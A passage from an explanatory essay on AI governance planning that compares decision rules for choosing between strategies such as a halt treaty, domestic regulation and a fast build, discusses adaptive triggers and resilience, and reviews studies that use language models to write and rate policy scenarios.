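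No theory works in all four rows, which is why Katzke and Bullock expect a robust theory of victory to be a set of conditional plans. The ministry might plan to offer inspectors if the great powers negotiate a halt, and to press for a share in the project's safety decisions if Washington starts a national project. In the meantime, it can look for measures that are needed under several theories. Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all of their nine visions, but a larger American lead over China is less valuable in visions meant to preserve a balance of power.

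Even cybersecurity could do harm in one scenario, where the threat of sabotage restrains rival states. Barnett and Scher explain that this threat works only if security keeps out terrorists but lets rival states see each other's progress and interfere with it. Perfect security would remove the restraint. The ministry's inspectors are a safer choice, because they could verify a halt, report dangers in a light-touch world, or give rival states the visibility that deterrence needs. They would help less in a world with a US national project, where the decisive events happen in a foreign laboratory.

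### Objections

Generals develop theories of victory by studying past wars, including ones they lost. Nobody has lived through the arrival of transformative AI, so a critic can reasonably call a theory of victory for it just a hopeful story. Military planners have a similar problem when they prepare for a war between major nuclear powers, which has never happened, but they can draw on other wars for parts of the problem, such as how alliances behave. AI strategists can do the same with treaties, sabotage and technology races. The parts with no precedent, above all whether people can control a system more capable than themselves, should get wide probability ranges instead of a confident score.

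People also disagree about what counts as winning. Modern Diplomacy's *Victory in Strategic Studies* (2021) notes that leaders often keep the term vague so that they can adjust their aims during a war. Bartholomees, a military historian at the US Army War College, gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who claimed victory after the First Gulf War. His army had been badly defeated, but his regime survived, which was what he wanted most. In AI governance, the Chinese government might see conquest in what the US government considers a successful national project. Such disagreement affects whether a plan is plausible as well as whether it is fair, since a government that expects to lose has a strong reason to block the plan. The analyst should therefore ask how each major power would describe the endgame.

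Some theories also conflict with each other. A foundation that funds both diplomacy towards a moratorium and lobbying to extend the American lead may be funding two groups that undo each other's work, because a visible race makes China less likely to trust an agreement. Katzke and Bullock want organisations to state their theories openly, where appropriate, to expose such conflicts. Someone who favours a treaty risks little by saying so, but a government that announced its plan for an AI Leviathan would be telling its rivals when to attack. The theories that planners most need to know about may therefore be unpublished, and the ministry should sometimes infer a government's theory from what it buys and builds.

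## Comparing strategies whose scores differ across scenarios

None of the three theories of victory was achievable in all four of Barnett and Scher's scenarios. Many comparisons have similarly mixed results. For example, one strategy may do best if rival powers cooperate and another if they race. The planner then needs a rule for choosing a strategy based on its scores across scenarios, and people who agree on every score can still choose differently because they use different rules.

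### Four rules applied to one table

Suppose a large government with leading AI developers in its territory is considering three strategies. It can seek a treaty that halts the development of the most advanced AI, regulate its own developers, or help them build as fast as possible while spending heavily on safety. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100. Real scores would come from threat models or theories of victory.

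| Strategy | Slow progress | Fast progress with cooperation | Fast progress with rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt treaty | 70 | 95 | 30 |
| Domestic regulation | 80 | 75 | 55 |
| Fast build with safety spending | 60 | 60 | 70 |

The *expected value* of a strategy is its average score, weighted by the probability of each scenario. If slow progress has a 30 percent chance, fast progress with cooperation 50 percent and fast progress with rivalry 20 percent, the treaty's expected value is 0.3 × 70 + 0.5 × 95 + 0.2 × 30 = 74.5. This is higher than the expected value of regulation (72.5) or the fast build (62).

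*Maximin* needs no probabilities. The planner finds each strategy's worst score and picks the strategy whose worst score is highest. The treaty's worst score is 30, regulation's is 55 and the fast build's is 60, so the planner picks the fast build.

*Minimax regret* compares each score with the best that any strategy achieves in the same scenario. If *v*(*a*, *s*) is the score of strategy *a* in scenario *s*, its regret there is

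*R*(*a*, *s*) = max *v*(*b*, *s*) − *v*(*a*, *s*), where *b* ranges over all the strategies.

The planner picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. The best scores in the three scenarios are 80, 95 and 70. Measured against these scores, regulation's regrets are 0, 20 and 15, so its largest is 20. The treaty's largest regret is 40, from the rivalry scenario, and the fast build's is 35, from the cooperation scenario, so the planner picks regulation.

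A *minimum acceptable score* only removes strategies. A minimum of 50 removes the treaty because of its score of 30, and the planner needs another rule to choose between the remaining two.

| Strategy | Expected score | Worst score | Largest regret | Floor of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt treaty | **74.5** | 30 | 40 | Fails |
| Domestic regulation | 72.5 | 55 | **20** | Passes |
| Fast build with safety spending | 62 | **60** | 35 | Passes |

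### How each rule can mislead

Expected value depends on the exact scores as well as the probabilities. If the treaty scored 20 under rivalry instead of 30, it would no longer lead regulation, and few analysts could say with confidence which number is right.

Maximin ranks strategies only by their worst scores. Regulation could score 100 in both of the other scenarios and would still lose to the fast build, because its worst score is 55 and the fast build's is 60. The result also depends on which scenarios are included. If somebody adds one in which AI kills everyone whatever the government does, every strategy has a worst score of 0 and maximin ranks them all equally.

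A stranger weakness of minimax regret is that adding a strategy nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose an adviser adds a plan to sabotage foreign data centres and scores it 10, 20 and 100. Its largest regret is 75, so it loses. But it raises the best score under rivalry from 70 to 100, which raises regulation's largest regret to 45. The fast build's largest regret is still 35, so it now wins. An official who wants a particular result could exploit this, so colleagues should agree on the list of strategies before anyone calculates regrets.

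The result depends on where the planner sets the floor. A floor above 55 and up to 60 leaves only the fast build, and a higher one rules out every strategy. The planner should therefore choose the floor before seeing the scores and be able to say what happens below it, for example that the government could no longer correct its mistakes.

Floors make most sense where strength in one respect can't make up for failure in another. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) used floors to test the published rules of five Western Australian universities against 15 scenarios, such as an AI system representing a student in an appeal. A case counted as governed only if the rules met a minimum on several points, including who decides and what procedure follows. Of the 75 cases, 55 failed. In 50 of those, the rules named somebody responsible but did not give enough criteria or procedure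 for a decision. Averaging the scores would have hidden this, because a well-written principle would have offset the missing decision procedure. One researcher did all the scoring, so a second team might get different totals.

A government can also combine rules. If it first removes strategies that score below 50 in any scenario and then compares expected scores, it chooses regulation. Regulation's expected score is 2 points lower than the treaty's, but it avoids the treaty's low score of 30.

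### The forecast that decides the choice

Scoring the table also tells the government which forecast to pay for. Keep the chance of slow progress at 30 percent and call the chance of fast progress with rivalry *r*, so that fast progress with cooperation has a chance of 0.7 − *r*. The expected scores are then

- 87.5 − 65*r* for the treaty,
- 76.5 − 20*r* for regulation,
- 60 + 10*r* for the fast build.

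The treaty beats regulation when 45*r* is less than 11, or when the chance of rivalry is below about 24 percent. Regulation is best from there up to 55 percent, and the fast build is best above that. The government's estimate of 20 percent is close to the first threshold, so a careful study of how rivals would behave is more useful than another estimate of when AGI will arrive.

The threshold falls as the chance of slow progress rises. If slow progress has a 50 percent chance, the treaty is favored only when the chance of rivalry is below 11 percent. If slow progress has a 10 percent chance, the limit is 38 percent. Forecasters who disagree about speed may therefore disagree about the treaty even if they agree about the chance of rivalry.

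If no study can narrow the range, the government can check how far each strategy's expected score falls behind the best one across all of it. As *r* goes from 0 to 70 percent, regulation is never more than 11 points behind, while the treaty can fall 25 points behind and the fast build 27.5. This is a better argument for regulation than its win under minimax regret, because it doesn't depend on a single cell.

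All these calculations assume that the choice of strategy doesn't change the probabilities of the scenarios, but a country's conduct can affect whether its rivals race. If campaigning for a treaty cut the chance of rivalry from 20 to 10 percent, the treaty's expected score would rise from 74.5 to 81. The government therefore needs conditional forecasts, with a separate set of probabilities for each strategy.

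### Robust Decision Making

Three scenarios can't reveal every way a treaty might fail. *Robust Decision Making* is a method for testing each strategy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures to find the conditions in which it fails. As RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes it, the people involved in a decision first define their objectives together. Analysts then build a computer model, run every strategy through many combinations of assumptions, and search the results for what the failures have in common. The planners revise the strategy and run it again.

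In an invented example, analysts simulate the treaty in 1,000 futures that differ in how well rivals can hide chips, how quickly training gets cheaper, how long inspections take and a dozen other respects. The treaty fails, scoring below 50, in 200 of them. A search program finds that it fails in 150 of the 180 futures where rivals hide more than 5 percent of their chips and the cost of training a dangerous model at least halves every year. Those 150 futures make up three quarters of the failures. The government can then add inspections of smaller data centres to the draft treaty and test whether it fails less often, and how much the extra inspections cost in futures where nobody cheats.

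Here analysts discover scenarios near the end of the exercise, instead of choosing them at the start as in most exercises. One such scenario is "hidden chips and cheap training," which matters because the treaty fails in it. But 200 failures in 1,000 runs aren't a probability, just as outcomes in a tabletop exercise aren't, so somebody still has to judge how likely the dangerous conditions are. The AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips is directly relevant to that judgment.

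Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied this method to climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They combined parts of published models into 100 different models of the climate and the economy, worked out the best emissions policy for each, and tested every policy in every model. They then picked the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. That is nearly thirty years earlier than under a policy that maximises average welfare, with every model counted as equally likely.

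Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and in the worst cases about fifteen times as much. The largest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, an effect that experts still dispute. A planner who thinks those models are wrong has a good reason to reject the 2050 date.

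Aversion to the worst case can't fully explain the gap of nearly thirty years, because Rennels and colleagues also picked the policy with the smallest *average* regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. If regret and welfare are in the same units and every model has equal weight, minimising average regret should give the same answer as maximising average welfare, because the best achievable score in each model doesn't depend on which policy the planner picks. In the table above, for example, regulation has both the highest unweighted average score (70) and the lowest average regret (11.7). Other possible causes of the gap include how Rennels and colleagues measured regret and which policies they compared. A government that adopted the method should ask its analysts for both calculations and an explanation of any difference.

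### Why AI policy has barely used the method

AI researchers have mostly proposed Robust Decision Making rather than used it. *Rebooting AI Governance* argues for bringing such methods to the field. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal for a software project or consultancy, says its author knows of nobody doing this for AI governance. The proposal's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The outcome could depend on whether the factories survive, what chips the United States has stockpiled, and whether the Dutch government restricts exports of chip-making machines. These factors can combine in too many ways to discuss around a table.

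In a self-described caricature, the proposal compares ordinary scenario planning to preparing for a game of Othello by predicting the opponent's most likely moves. One unexpected move makes the preparation worthless. It would be better to test a general policy, such as keeping as many moves open as possible, over billions of simulated games and find out where it does badly.

But the rules of Othello are known, and climate modellers at least have published equations to combine, while nobody has a tested model of how Beijing would respond to an AI treaty. A simulation would have to rely on someone's guess, and running it 10,000 times wouldn't improve that guess. Another limitation, acknowledged in the proposal, is that several think tanks adapting the same model would tend to make the same mistakes. The method is probably most useful for the parts of a policy that analysts can model reasonably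 well, such as how many hidden chips inspectors would miss, with the politics left to games and expert judgement.

### Betting on the likeliest worlds

Another approach is to ask in which scenarios extra effort would do the most good. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorts four plans by how much political will they need and describes a fifth situation in which almost nobody is trying.

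| Plan | Who is willing to act | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | One to three years of lead time for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months of work on misalignment, then a fast and possibly rough handover to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Limited computing power for reducing risk and preparing a handover that is plausibly safe |
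| E | Almost nobody | Attempts to increase political will |

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. The total risk is the sum of each plan's risk multiplied by the probability of the level of will that plan assumes. The total falls if greater will becomes more likely or if a plan is made to work better at the existing level of will.

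Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A removes 0.68 points of total risk. Suppose Plan D has a 40 percent chance of happening and better techniques could lower the risk under it by 5 points. They would remove 2 points of total risk. To match that, campaigners for international cooperation would have to move about 3 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A. After weighing the probabilities and risks, Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

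This differs from betting on the most likely world. If a world has a 60 percent chance but effort could lower its risk by only 1 point, effort there removes 0.6 points of expected risk. A world with a 20 percent chance where effort could lower risk by 5 points is the better target, because effort there removes 1 point. The ranking also depends on who is planning. A safety researcher in a company mostly has to take political will as given, but a government can change it. A minister who read the recommendation and left safety to the companies would be giving up Plans A and B, which only governments can carry out.

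*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggests looking for the paths to success that depend on the fewest conditions, and interprets Barnett and Scher's report as showing that a halt depends on the fewest. Counting conditions is a useful first check, but a plan that depends on one condition with a 10 percent chance of holding is much less likely to succeed than a plan that depends on three conditions with an 80 percent chance each.

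### Preparing for the worst

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that American presidents rarely choose their crises. The attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an administration's plans. Policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms they might take.

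This is similar to maximin, but a government that applies maximin to the table builds as fast as it can in every scenario, whereas Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to adapt their plans if a crisis comes. Leaders can prepare this way while seeking a treaty. A plan for the worst case may need a few officials and a budget for exercises, but a strategy that assumes the worst commits the whole country.

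Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against putting most weight on short timelines. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the damage could be severe. If the government prepares and transformative AI comes in 2050 instead, it will have built evaluation laboratories and hired experts somewhat early, but they will still be useful. The argument against is that some precautions do lasting harm. Badly designed rules favour large companies over startups and may stop people from using AI for defence, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempt as a result. The argument for precaution also has no clear limit, because supporters of almost any precaution can point to a small chance of catastrophe.

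Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different measures. The first supports spending on expertise and equipment that will keep its value, and the second counts against restrictions that do a lot of harm if the feared future doesn't happen. In the invented table, the fast build gives up 35 points if rivals cooperate, which is a lot to lose for insurance.

### Measures that help in every scenario

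People who disagree about the future can still agree on some measures. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that panels on the global risks of AGI converged strongly on "no-regrets" actions that improve preparedness. For a government, Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track capabilities and forums for international coordination. These should be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different kind of technology.

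The name is misleading, because a measure that helps in every scenario can still have regret in the technical sense if the same money would have done more elsewhere. Such measures also don't settle the hardest choice, which here is between the treaty and regulation. If better testing adds 3 points to every cell of the table, the government should probably pay for it, but the treaty is still 2 points ahead of regulation on expected value and far behind it on worst score.

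In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably spread and be controlled like earlier general-purpose technologies. They think policymakers should aim for *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They reject expected-value calculations for catastrophic AI risk because there is no reference class or exact model from which to calculate the probabilities. They also doubt that compromise will work, because defences against one future can make another worse. For example, restricting AI to a few organisations might help contain a superintelligence, but it also concentrates power and leaves many services dependent on the same model.

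Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. They expect three to help in any future:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press;
- building capacity, through research on risks, transparency rules and technical expertise in government;
- direct precautions, such as early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth group of measures would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. It includes promoting competition through models that anyone can download. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously while becoming better prepared to change course.

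That recommendation is hard to defend without estimating how likely each scenario is. Suppose releasing open models scores 5 points in a normal future and -50 if superintelligence arrives. Release is then worthwhile only if the chance of superintelligence is below about 9 percent (5/55). Anyone who recommends release without giving a probability is still assuming that the chance is low enough or that the harm is small. Being ready to change course doesn't help much, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

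Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case about how long restrictions would last. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restricting access therefore delays wide availability by only months, unless governments go much further and control which research and models people may share. A single discovery that makes training cheaper could defeat the restrictions, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defences. But a few months are valuable if hospitals and power companies use them to repair their systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders that time.

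The essay calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any harm has been shown, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Immediate licensing, the first of the ministry's drafts, acts before harm has been shown and restricts people who aren't responsible for it. The ministry's inspectors do neither if they only watch and report.

Governments have done little about resilience, even though it seems useful. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the number of agencies and legislators who have to work together, whereas a president can impose a restriction alone. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds an economic reason. Everyone benefits if society withstands shocks, but only a few have to slow down or pay for standby capacity, so each of them waits for the others. A planner should score resilience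 as a government would carry it out, with the usual delays and budget cuts.

### Riding out the race

RAND has published two strategies that apply resilience to competition between states. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race to AGI or restrict progress. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy is meant to deter a war over AI and keep future leaders' options open, however AGI arrives.

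Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues on economic grounds that winning the race to advanced AI brings continuing benefits, but accidents and misuse bring continuing losses, and the country with the largest net benefit over time comes out ahead. Suppose one country gets advanced AI now, gains 10 points a year from it and loses 6 a year to AI-related disasters. Another gets it three years later, also gains 10 a year, but loses only 3. After *t* years, the first has 4*t* points and the second has 7(*t* − 3), so the second overtakes the first after seven years.

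That sum fails if the leader can use its first three years to stop the latecomer from ever catching up. Jackson tests resilience in four scenarios between radical abundance and cataclysm, and expects it to matter more as AI accidents become more severe and spread further. This supports resilience across a wide middle range but gives a government no guidance for the extremes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, states openly that a similar strategy assumes a transition that has many steps, takes a long time and gives uneven power. If superintelligence gives its first owner control within weeks, there may be no long transition to endure. A planner who favors Rideout should therefore include takeoff speed among the parameters.

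### Adaptive plans with triggers

The government could also use an *adaptive plan*, which starts with one strategy and states in advance what evidence would make the planner change it. For example, the government could sign the halt treaty with a clause that lets it leave and switch to a fast build if inspectors find a large secret project. Suppose switching late scores 55 points under rivalry, compared with 30 for staying in a broken treaty. The treaty's scores then become 70, 95 and 55.

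| Strategy | Expected score | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with an exit clause | **79.5** | 55 | **15** |
| Domestic regulation | 72.5 | 55 | 20 |
| Fast build with safety spending | 62 | **60** | 35 |

The revised treaty has the highest expected value and the smallest maximum regret, and it passes the floor of 50. These results depend on the government noticing the secret project in time. If the probability of that is *q*, and the treaty scores 55 when it happens and 30 otherwise, the treaty's average score under rivalry is 30 + 25*q*. *q* must be at least 80 percent for the treaty to reach the floor of 50 and to match regulation's largest regret. A strict user of maximin would treat late discovery as a separate scenario with a score of 30 instead of averaging the two outcomes.

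*Radical Optionality* proposes an approach based on keeping such options open. It assumes, among other things, that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years and that its risks, its benefits and the right response are profoundly uncertain. Under those assumptions, a government should care a good deal about whether it can reverse a decision.

As examples of triggers, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect long timelines should reconsider if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. They also match the type of evidence to the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, although the government has to build the payment system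 years earlier. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts.

Such triggers are hard to use. The AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, but this estimate doesn't show what share of the research AI had automated, and the companies hold most of the data that would. If discoveries are getting harder, more automation might only keep progress at its old pace. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but none of them alone changed policy dramatically.

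But a trigger that only leads to another discussion is too weak. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for the same set of scenarios. Each plan would state what evidence would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Organisations could lose a deposit if they failed to act as promised. Comparing the plans beforehand could reveal that two agencies each expect the other to shut down a data centre. The registry wouldn't settle where to set a trigger, which loses credibility if it goes off too easily and lets harm build up if it goes off too rarely.

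### When there is no time to react

The most serious objection to triggers is that fast progress may leave too little time between the warning and the danger. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can do tasks that take a person *L* hours, the length of task it can handle doubles every *d* months, and the government needs *D* months to respond. The trigger must then go off when AI can do tasks of

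*L* × 2^(−*D*/*d*) hours.

Here *L* is 640 hours, or sixteen working weeks. Sarma and colleagues cite a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The table compares that doubling time with a shorter, assumed one.

| Doubling time | Trigger if the government needs 18 months | Trigger if it needs 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 108 hours | 476 hours |
| 3 months | 10 hours | 320 hours |

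The Government Office for Science put the task length at 12 hours in February 2026. If task length doubles every three months and parliament needs 18 months, that estimate was already above the 10-hour trigger, so waiting for a signal makes no sense.

Even a well-chosen trigger can be activated late if the evidence is secret. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* warns that when everyone has reason to hide information, a warning sign may become visible only when it is time to act. Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest timelines, the most important decisions may come before the evidence that would settle them. They conclude that governments should prepare for several scenarios now, starting with measures they can carry out quickly.

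The ministry can shorten its response time more easily than it can improve its forecasts. The dormant licence shortens it by having parliament vote before the warning. If this cuts the response from 18 months to three, the ministry can wait until AI handles 320-hour tasks before triggering it, even in the faster world. The ministry would still have to write the licence conditions, train the inspectors and secure access to the developers' test results before then, because none of those would fit into the three months.

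## Using language models to write scenarios and rate policies

The ministry still has to write the conditions of its dormant licence. If its lawyers propose 20 optional clauses, there are just over a million possible packages (2²⁰), too many for a panel of people to score. A language model can write a short scenario for a package and rate it within minutes, so researchers have begun to use them for both jobs. But no person reads most of the scenarios behind the final ranking.

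### The same story with and without a law

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, developed the basic procedure. (Julia Barnett, the lead author, is not the Barnett who wrote with Scher.) They began with 50 types of harm that generative AI might do through the news, a list that Kieslich and colleagues had drawn from the stories of 119 people. The procedure has four steps:

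1. GPT-4 writes a short story, set in the United States in 2029, that shows one of the harms. The prompt tells it not to analyse the harm or offer solutions.
2. GPT-4 rewrites the story as if a law were in force. Here the law was Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires transparency about AI-generated content.
3. Two researchers check that the stories show the intended harm.
4. People rate both versions from 1 to 5 on several scales, including severity and magnitude, meaning how many people the harm could affect. The difference between the two ratings is the law's score.

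The study had 234 raters, with six rating each of the 117 pairs of stories. Average severity fell by 0.38 points from 3.66, and average magnitude by 0.23 points from 3.79. Neither rating fell significantly for harms to education, security and social cohesion, so the raters did not simply prefer any story that mentioned a law.

In the original story of one pair, an AI system invents a scandal and a politician drops out of an election. In the rewritten story, the article carries an "AI-generated" label and readers pay attention to the fact-checkers. GPT-4 wrote that readers heed the labels, so the raters were judging a world in which labels work. Their scores don't show whether real readers would heed them, which a legislator would want to know. The rated severity of job loss also fell, by 0.78 points, although labeling articles doesn't restore journalists' jobs.

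The method therefore measures how much a policy seems to reduce harm in a story, not the effect of an actual law. Barnett and colleagues recommend using it to decide which policies should get a proper trial.

### A score for packages of measures

People can rate one law this way, but not thousands of packages. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, therefore had a language model do the rating as well. They studied three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism in the media. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against the first, 16 against the second and 26 against the third. Each measure names who should do what, for example that schools should teach digital literacy. The score of a package is

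*F* = α*M* − β*C* + γ*D*.

- *M* is harm reduction. It equals 0.65 times the fall in severity plus 0.35 times the fall in magnitude, averaged over three stories.
- *C* is cost. The four researchers rated each measure from 1 (manageable within existing budgets) to 3 (needs substantial new money), and the package costs the sum. They gave a 4 to any measure that one of them considered legally or technically unworkable.
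- *D* is public support. Members of the public rated each measure's priority from 1 to 3 and their agreement with it from 1 to 7. *D* is the product of the two, averaged over the package.

This is a weighted multi-criteria score. The weights α, β and γ express how much the planner cares about each criterion, whereas the weights in an expected value are probabilities.

The raw terms have very different ranges. Ten measures that cost 2 each add up to 20 points, but harm reduction can't exceed 4 points on a five-point scale, so with equal weights cost would decide almost everything. To prevent this, Barnett and colleagues generated 1,000 random packages for each harm and calculated the mean and standard deviation of severity, magnitude, cost and support. They then replaced each value *x* with

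*z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation.

A value of 1 now means one standard deviation above a typical random package on any criterion.

Standardising makes the weights harder to interpret. Equal weights mean that one standard deviation of cost matters as much as one of harm reduction, and both standard deviations depend on which measures are on the list. Adding a few very expensive measures increases the standard deviation of cost, so each point of cost counts for less and the ranking of the existing packages can change. As with minimax regret, colleagues should settle the list first.

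A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. Suppose package A scores 10 on harm reduction and 0 on low cost, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. With any weights that sum to 1, either A or B gets at least 5 and C gets 4, so C never wins, even though neither A nor B beats it on both criteria. Barnett and colleagues accept this limitation because their method requires planners to state their priorities before they see the results.

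### Searching two billion packages

The 31 measures against manipulation can be combined into 2³¹ packages, about 2.1 billion. Leaving out the nine unworkable measures reduces the number to 2²², about 4.2 million. That is still too many, because the model has to rewrite and rate three stories for each package.

Barnett and colleagues used a *genetic algorithm*, which searches by combining good solutions. It represents each package as a row of ones and zeros, where 1 means that the package includes the measure. The search for manipulation started with about 200 random packages and repeated these steps:

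1. Score every package.
2. Draw pairs of "parents" at random, giving packages with higher scores a better chance.
3. In 80 percent of pairs, swap a stretch of the two rows. With six measures, 110010 and 001101 could swap their middle two digits and become 111110 and 000001.
4. Flip each digit with a 3 percent chance, so that measures missing from both parents can appear.
5. Carry the three best packages over unchanged, and stop when new rounds bring no improvement.

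The algorithm tests only a small fraction of the packages and may settle on a good one when a better one exists. A run for one harm and one set of weights cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days. The ministry doesn't need a search for its three drafts, since a model can rewrite the same stories under each. It might use a search for the 20 clauses.

### What different weights selected

The table shows results averaged over the three harms. The last column weights the fall in severity by 0.65 and the fall in magnitude by 0.35, both on the original five-point scales.

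| Weights (harm, cost, support) | Measures chosen, with range | Fall in severity | Fall in magnitude | Harm reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 (1–2) | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Mostly support (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 2 (1–2) | 1.19 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Mostly cost (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 2 (1–2) | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| No support (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 3 (2–4) | 1.67 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Mostly harm (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 5 (3–8) | 1.58 | 1.43 | 1.53 |
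| No cost (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 7 (3–13) | 1.73 | 1.63 | 1.70 |
| Harm only (1, 0, 0) | 11 (7–15) | 1.76 | 1.60 | 1.70 |

Harm reduction rises only from 1.21 with one or two measures to 1.70 with about eleven, and three well-chosen measures already achieve 1.61. The measures may overlap, but the original stories also average only 342 words, which leaves little room to show what eleven laws would do. In one rewritten story, eight measures against manipulation are in force, but most are mentioned only in passing, and an article recommending pesticide for weight loss still circulates.

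Equal weights select so few measures partly because the formula adds up cost but averages support. The most popular measure against manipulation is for technology companies to be open about the data they collect and use. It has a cost score of 2 and a support score of 19.74. The next most popular is for news publishers to disclose any use of AI, with a cost score of 1 and a support score of 18.90. Adding it raises the package's total cost score from 2 to 3 and lowers its average support to 19.32. If the standard deviation is 4 for cost and 1 for support, the second measure must improve harm reduction by 0.67 standard deviations (0.25 + 0.42) to be worth adding, even though it has the lowest possible cost score and almost everybody likes it.

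If harm reduction has no weight, the best package always contains exactly one measure, whatever the public and the experts think. This is because the most popular measure in any larger package costs less than the whole package and has at least as much support as the package's average. The formula therefore guaranteed the single measures that Barnett and colleagues got in those runs. They averaged support to avoid rewarding packages for including everything, but summing the costs already discourages that. An analyst could instead add up how far each measure's support lies above or below a neutral score.

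The cost ratings have a similar flaw, because they count only the burden on whoever takes the action. Fact-checking every story is rated 3 for news publishers, but a government order requiring publishers and technology companies to check facts is rated 1, because the government only has to issue it. A search that uses these ratings will favour orders over the work they require.

When cost had no weight, the search also chose unworkable measures in two thirds of runs. Four of the 12 measures in one package against sensationalism were unworkable, including a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts. Barnett and colleagues recommend removing such measures before the search, which is safer than relying on a cost score to exclude them.

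With the three harms combined and weighted equally, the search chose an average of eight measures from a joint list of 62, but hardly any from the unemployment list. Fair rules for layoffs, for example, do nothing to prevent voter manipulation, so they add little to an average over all three harms. A government that cares about each harm should set a minimum for each.

The winning packages also varied from run to run. Barnett and colleagues ran the search twice for each harm and set of weights, and two thirds of the packages they found were unique. A measure that appears in many packages is therefore more informative than any single winning package. For example, openness about data appeared in 69 percent of the packages against manipulation.

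### How closely the model matched human raters

Barnett and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the rater, and it played five judges, ranging from a venture capitalist to a concerned parent. They adjusted the prompt until the model's ratings resembled the ones people had given the 2024 stories. This was hard because those people had barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.07 on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect.

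In the final test, 109 Americans rated 18 stories about the three harms, with about 36 ratings per story. The model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility.

High correlations are possible despite the low agreement because averaging cancels out individual differences. If 0.07 is the typical correlation between two raters, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

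0.07*k* / (1 + 0.07(*k* − 1)),

which is 0.31 for six raters and 0.73 for 36. The model can therefore follow the average reaction fairly well while remaining a poor guide to any individual's. Its errors were larger for stories on which people disagreed more. Barnett and colleagues found no significant differences by gender, race or age, but a group that makes up a few percent of the population could still react differently without affecting the average.

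The test was also small, with only eighteen stories. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.92 for the severity correlation and from 0.21 to 0.84 for the plausibility correlation. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that the model can tell a good package from a slightly better one, which the search requires, because a model could get a high correlation just by rating grim stories above mild ones.

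The model may overestimate how much policies help. In 2024, human raters estimated that the transparency law reduced the severity of political manipulation by 0.67 points and of unemployment by 0.56. In 2026, the model estimated an average reduction of 1.28 for packages of one or two measures. The later packages may be better because the search selected them, but a search that keeps the highest of many imperfect scores also tends to keep scores that are too high by chance.

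### When the same model writes and judges

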